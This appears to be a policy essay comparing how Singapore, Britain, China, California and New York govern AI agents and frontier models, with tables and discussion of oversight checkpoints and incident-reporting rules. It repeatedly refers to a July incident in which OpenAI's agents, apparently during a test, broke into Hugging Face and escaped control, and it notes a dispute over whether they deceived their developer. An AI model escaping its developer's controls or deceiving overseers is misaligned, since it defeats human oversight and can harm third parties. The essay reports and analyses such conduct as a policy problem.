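The new majority will end Johnson's control of the House schedule, but the other obstacles will remain. If Democrats hold 51 Senate seats, they will need nine Republicans to reach 60 votes and 16 to override a veto. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and a bill he is willing to sign would probably have to build on the commitments the companies made at the White House. Cruz and his allies would still want it to override state laws.

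## How other governments and US states have responded

The US federal government faces obstacles that Britain, Singapore and China don't, such as the Senate's 60-vote rule and the dispute over state laws. These obstacles may not be the main cause of the US delay, because the other three governments haven't quickly imposed strict rules on agents either. Singapore chose voluntary guidance, Britain has relied on existing laws, and China has issued a policy document that leaves most binding duties for later. California and New York went further by placing legal duties on the developers of the most advanced models, and Congress and the president have both tried to override laws of this kind.

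### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's digital minister launched a framework for AI agents in Davos on 22 January 2026. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. Raji and Bashir, who reviewed the academic literature in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), also knew of no other government framework devoted to agents. China issued one in May 2026. Companies can ignore the framework from Singapore without penalty, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that they remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

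IMDA, a Singaporean government agency, wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that use agents. Its advice covers four areas: limiting risks beforehand, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls, and promoting responsible use. For example, a shop that followed it would first decide which systems its returns agent could access, and whether the agent could change records or only read them. It would name the people responsible for the agent and require their approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It would test the agent before launch, introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it. It would also tell users what the agent can do, and train employees so that they don't forget how to do the work themselves.

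The framework separates what an agent can do from how freely it decides what to do. An agent that plans its own work but can only read order histories can do little damage, while one that follows a detailed script but can issue refunds might empty an account if the script has a mistake. A compute threshold doesn't capture either difference.

IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do once a company uses them at scale. It therefore recommends approval at important checkpoints, and regular audits of whether the people giving approval are still paying attention. The May revision suggests tracking how often they overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its refund decisions wrong and a manager reviews 400 of them. The chance that none of the 400 needed correcting is:

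0.98^400 ≈ 0.03%

If she approved all 400, she was almost certainly not checking them properly. The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent and that she could have recognised them.

Singapore could publish this guidance quickly because a voluntary text needs no vote in parliament, no penalties and no exact boundary. IMDA writes that there is no consensus on what an agent is, and lists some common features instead of defining the term. Leaving the term undefined is harder for a legislature that wants to impose fines, because companies need to know whether the law applies to them. IMDA also had a general AI framework from 2020 to build on. It revised the new guidance within four months, after more than 60 companies commented. The pacing problem predicts that guidance will appear faster than statutes.

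Singapore chose guidance over a law, although its governing party has held a large majority in parliament since independence and had the votes to pass one. The ministry describes its approach as putting guardrails in place while leaving space for innovation. India similarly published AI guidelines in November 2025 and decided that it did not need a separate law yet. South Korea passed a general AI law, which took effect on the day Singapore launched its framework, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

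Singapore's framework would have done little about the July break-in at Hugging Face. The framework is aimed at organisations that deploy agents, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its own models could hack.

### Britain's missing bill

Before it won the July 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the promise that month in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation. It had a majority of more than 150 seats in the House of Commons and, unlike the US federal government, did not have to negotiate with states. By the end of March 2026, it still had not introduced a bill to create the rules.

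In February 2025, the *Guardian* reported that British ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. American policy may therefore have slowed regulation in Britain too. A dispute over whether AI companies could train their models on copyrighted work then took up much of Parliament's time on AI.

Four British regulators, responsible for competition, finance, data protection and communications, published a joint paper on agents on 31 March. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) is a "foresight paper" meant to start a discussion, and the regulators state that it does not indicate current or future policy. Its firmest conclusion is that existing British law applies to agents. Data protection rules, for instance, require traceable logs and meaningful human involvement. A shop's agent could concern all four regulators at once, as the law firm Lewis Silkin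 also stresses to its clients.

The competition regulator, the CMA, had published more practical guidance on 9 March. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the CMA expects traders to have people regularly review how their agents handle refunds and complaints, and to correct an agent promptly if it breaks the rules. The guidance creates no new duty, but since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. A large retailer whose agent wrongly refused refunds for a month could therefore face such a fine.

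The DRCF regulators were less prepared for more independent agents. They sorted AI into five levels and placed most products in use at the second or third, where the system suggests actions or completes a limited task after a person authorises it. An agent at the fourth level starts and coordinates long pieces of work without constant prompting, and one at the fifth manages resources and improves itself. The DRCF described both levels as still largely theoretical. Less than four months later, a large group of OpenAI's agents coordinated the break-in at Hugging Face.

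The regulators may well have been right about the products on sale, because OpenAI's agents were in a test. But a regulator who watches only what companies sell will learn about new capabilities late. The paper also covers only risks that the four member regulators have a mandate to address, and none of them is responsible for stopping an agent from escaping its developer. The UK AI Security Institute studies this danger, but ministers set it up without legal powers, so it depends on developers' cooperation.

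### China's policy for agents

China addressed AI agents in national policy before the summer's incidents. On 8 May 2026, its internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry jointly issued "Implementation Opinions" on agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In an official Q&A on the Opinions (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China listed leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour among the reasons for issuing them. It also restated the government's target for more than 70% of potential users to adopt agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027, so officials are supposed to both restrain agents and promote their use.

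According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the document calls for a clear division between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's permission, and decisions the agent may make alone. Users must be able to find out what the agent has decided and have the final say. At the returns desk, an agent might answer questions on its own and ask before paying a large refund, while only the manager could change the returns policy.

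Controls also vary with the setting. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents at all, and to apply measures such as registration, testing and product recalls. Entertainment and ordinary office work face lighter controls, mainly self-assessment and industry rules. HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) counts 19 priority areas of use, including energy, health care, the courts and banking. This approach considers the damage an agent could do in its job, but an office agent that runs for a month would still face the lighter controls.

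Most of the document gives tasks to officials and standards bodies, often in terms such as "explore" and "encourage". Companies will face binding duties mainly through existing laws and the sector rules and standards that follow. A narrower Chinese measure, which sets binding rules for AI services that imitate human relationships, prompted companies to act before it took effect on 15 July. Ten days before that date, Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba were moving to disable customised humanlike agents in their apps. The measure mostly concerns companionship, not long tasks. China, like Europe and the United States, first imposed firm limits on products whose victims are easy to picture.

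In June, China also published its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives each one a digital identity (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). NIST was still setting out design principles for agent identity in October. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, China can keep up because its regulators take a "small-incision" approach, adding narrow rules for particular technologies to existing cybersecurity and data laws. Chinese agencies also don't have to win over an independent legislature or an opposition party.

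The clearest official concern about long-horizon agents appears in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September by TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards. Its preface mentions breakthroughs in planning long tasks and warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, so people need to watch whether it will develop faster than they can foresee and control. An appendix covers managing the risks of agents. On the same day, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

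Framework 3.0 is not mandatory, however. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told China Daily that regulators may use it as a benchmark (*Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). The framework makes innovation its first priority. Geopolitechs describes China's approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way".

Many Chinese experts also doubt the more alarming scenarios. According to Geopolitechs, they argue that an agent could escape control only if people gave it unlimited resources and permissions, and that in practice people can limit its computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. This is a reasonable answer to the idea of an all-powerful machine, and ordinary engineering supports it. But it depends on the limits holding, and OpenAI's limits failed in July.

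On 4 November, a state research institute led 20 Chinese organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, in signing a "self-discipline convention" on agents. The Opinions had encouraged companies to write such rules. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures, which include security and user protection but also faster deployment of agents in industry. American executives had signed their own voluntary commitment at the White House five weeks earlier. A Chinese company may feel less free than an American one to break such a promise, because the institute belongs to the ministry that regulates the industry.

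### California's two attempts

California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut down every copy under its control. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

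The bill would have covered agents, including those that a company used only internally, though it did not single them out. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and imposed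 strict standards on even basic functions of a large model.

Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings has some merit, but the developer of a very capable model can't know every setting where customers will use it, and an agent that escapes during testing hasn't been deployed in any setting yet. His first objection also supported a broader law, but the veto left California with no law of this kind for another year.

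Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more openness, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener used much of this in a new bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, almost 23 months after Wiener introduced the first bill.

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, explain how they followed it. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user,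 or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

The duties on internal use matter most for long-horizon agents, because companies use their newest agents for their own research before releasing them. A developer's plan must cover the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California addresses the risks of internal use more directly than the Chinese Opinions and the British regulators' paper, which concentrate on agents used by customers and businesses.

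SB 53's reporting rules are weaker than those in SB 1047, the vetoed bill. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the July break-in, and whether the agents deceived OpenAI and what the test was designed to provoke are both open to dispute, so the company could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report. SB 1047's trigger was a model acting in ways no user had requested, which fits the break-in much better.

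The penalties are also small, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which OpenAI earned about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Publishing a false or incomplete plan could still damage a company's reputation, and SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. That protection may matter more than the fines, since employees are most likely to know how a company uses its unreleased agents.

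### New York follows California

Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Bores later became the main target of AI money in the congressional primaries. The act began as a stricter bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

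Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines will be limited to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. The duties start on 1 January 2027, so the law did not apply to any of the incidents of 2026.

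California and New York both passed AI laws before any AI disaster had occurred, which counts somewhat against the theory that governments need a focusing event before they act. But in each state the stricter version failed, and the law that passed mainly requires developers to describe their own precautions. Laws like these may be the most a legislature can pass without a disaster.

### The attempts to override state laws

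Republicans in Congress first tried to stop state AI laws with a moratorium. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and on 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to one. At the time, Congress had no federal standard to replace the state laws.

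Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also required the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. A president can't cancel a state law by himself, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI development, and the Obernolte–Trahan bill and Cruz's September talks both took up the idea. Congress had not passed any such measure by early December.

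The case for a single national rule is weaker for frontier developers than for other AI companies. State legislators have introduced hundreds of bills on subjects such as hiring software, chatbots and deepfakes, and a small company that sells across the country could struggle to follow them all. The rules for frontier developers differ much less between states, because New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. They also apply to only a handful of very large companies, which can afford to file two similar reports.

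The push to preempt state laws threatens the states and has probably delayed federal action too. Each new state law gives Democrats more to lose by accepting preemption. But companies facing several state laws have more reason to support a reasonable federal one, so the states may eventually push Congress to act.

### Which barriers are general

The table compares the measures, with speed counted from the first public promise or bill where there was one.

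| Measure | Speed | Binding force | Coverage of long-horizon agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Published January 2026; revised in under four months | Voluntary | Names agents; aimed at organisations that deploy them |
| Britain's AI bill | Promised July 2024; not introduced by the end of March 2026 | None so far; existing law applies | Regulators' paper names agents but excludes risks outside their mandates |
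| China's Opinions | Issued May 2026 | Policy for agencies; stricter controls in sensitive sectors | Names agents; sorts them by setting |
| California's SB 53 | 23 months from the first bill to taking effect | Fines of up to $1 million | Covers frontier models, including internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed June 2025; applies from January 2027 | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Close to SB 53 |

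The measures for agents that were adopted most quickly are the least binding, and the two state laws with fines don't single out agents. The European Union's AI Act has much larger penalties, but it took years to negotiate and is poorly suited to agents. None of the measures in the table imposes stricter legal duties on an agent because it runs longer between checks.

Governments generally seem reluctant to slow the industry. Singapore, Britain and China have very different political systems, but all present innovation as a main aim of their policies on agents. Governments also cite each other as a reason for caution about regulating. American officials point to China, British ministers reportedly waited for Washington, and China doesn't want to depend on foreign technology for its agents. The Senate's 60-vote rule and the preemption dispute are specific to the United States, but Britain's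 experience suggests that removing them would not guarantee a law.

These comparisons cannot show how much each barrier matters, because the governments also differ in size, legal tradition, party politics and whether leading developers are based there. Five or six cases are too few to separate these causes. Publishing a document is also a poor measure of success, and there are no figures yet on whether companies in Singapore or China have fewer accidents with agents than companies elsewhere.

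California's two bills make a better comparison because the governor, the sponsor and most of the companies were the same in both years. Newsom's own experts and Anthropic supported the second bill. But that bill also dropped the shutdown requirement, the annual audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models, so no one can say whether Newsom would have signed a stricter bill with the same support.
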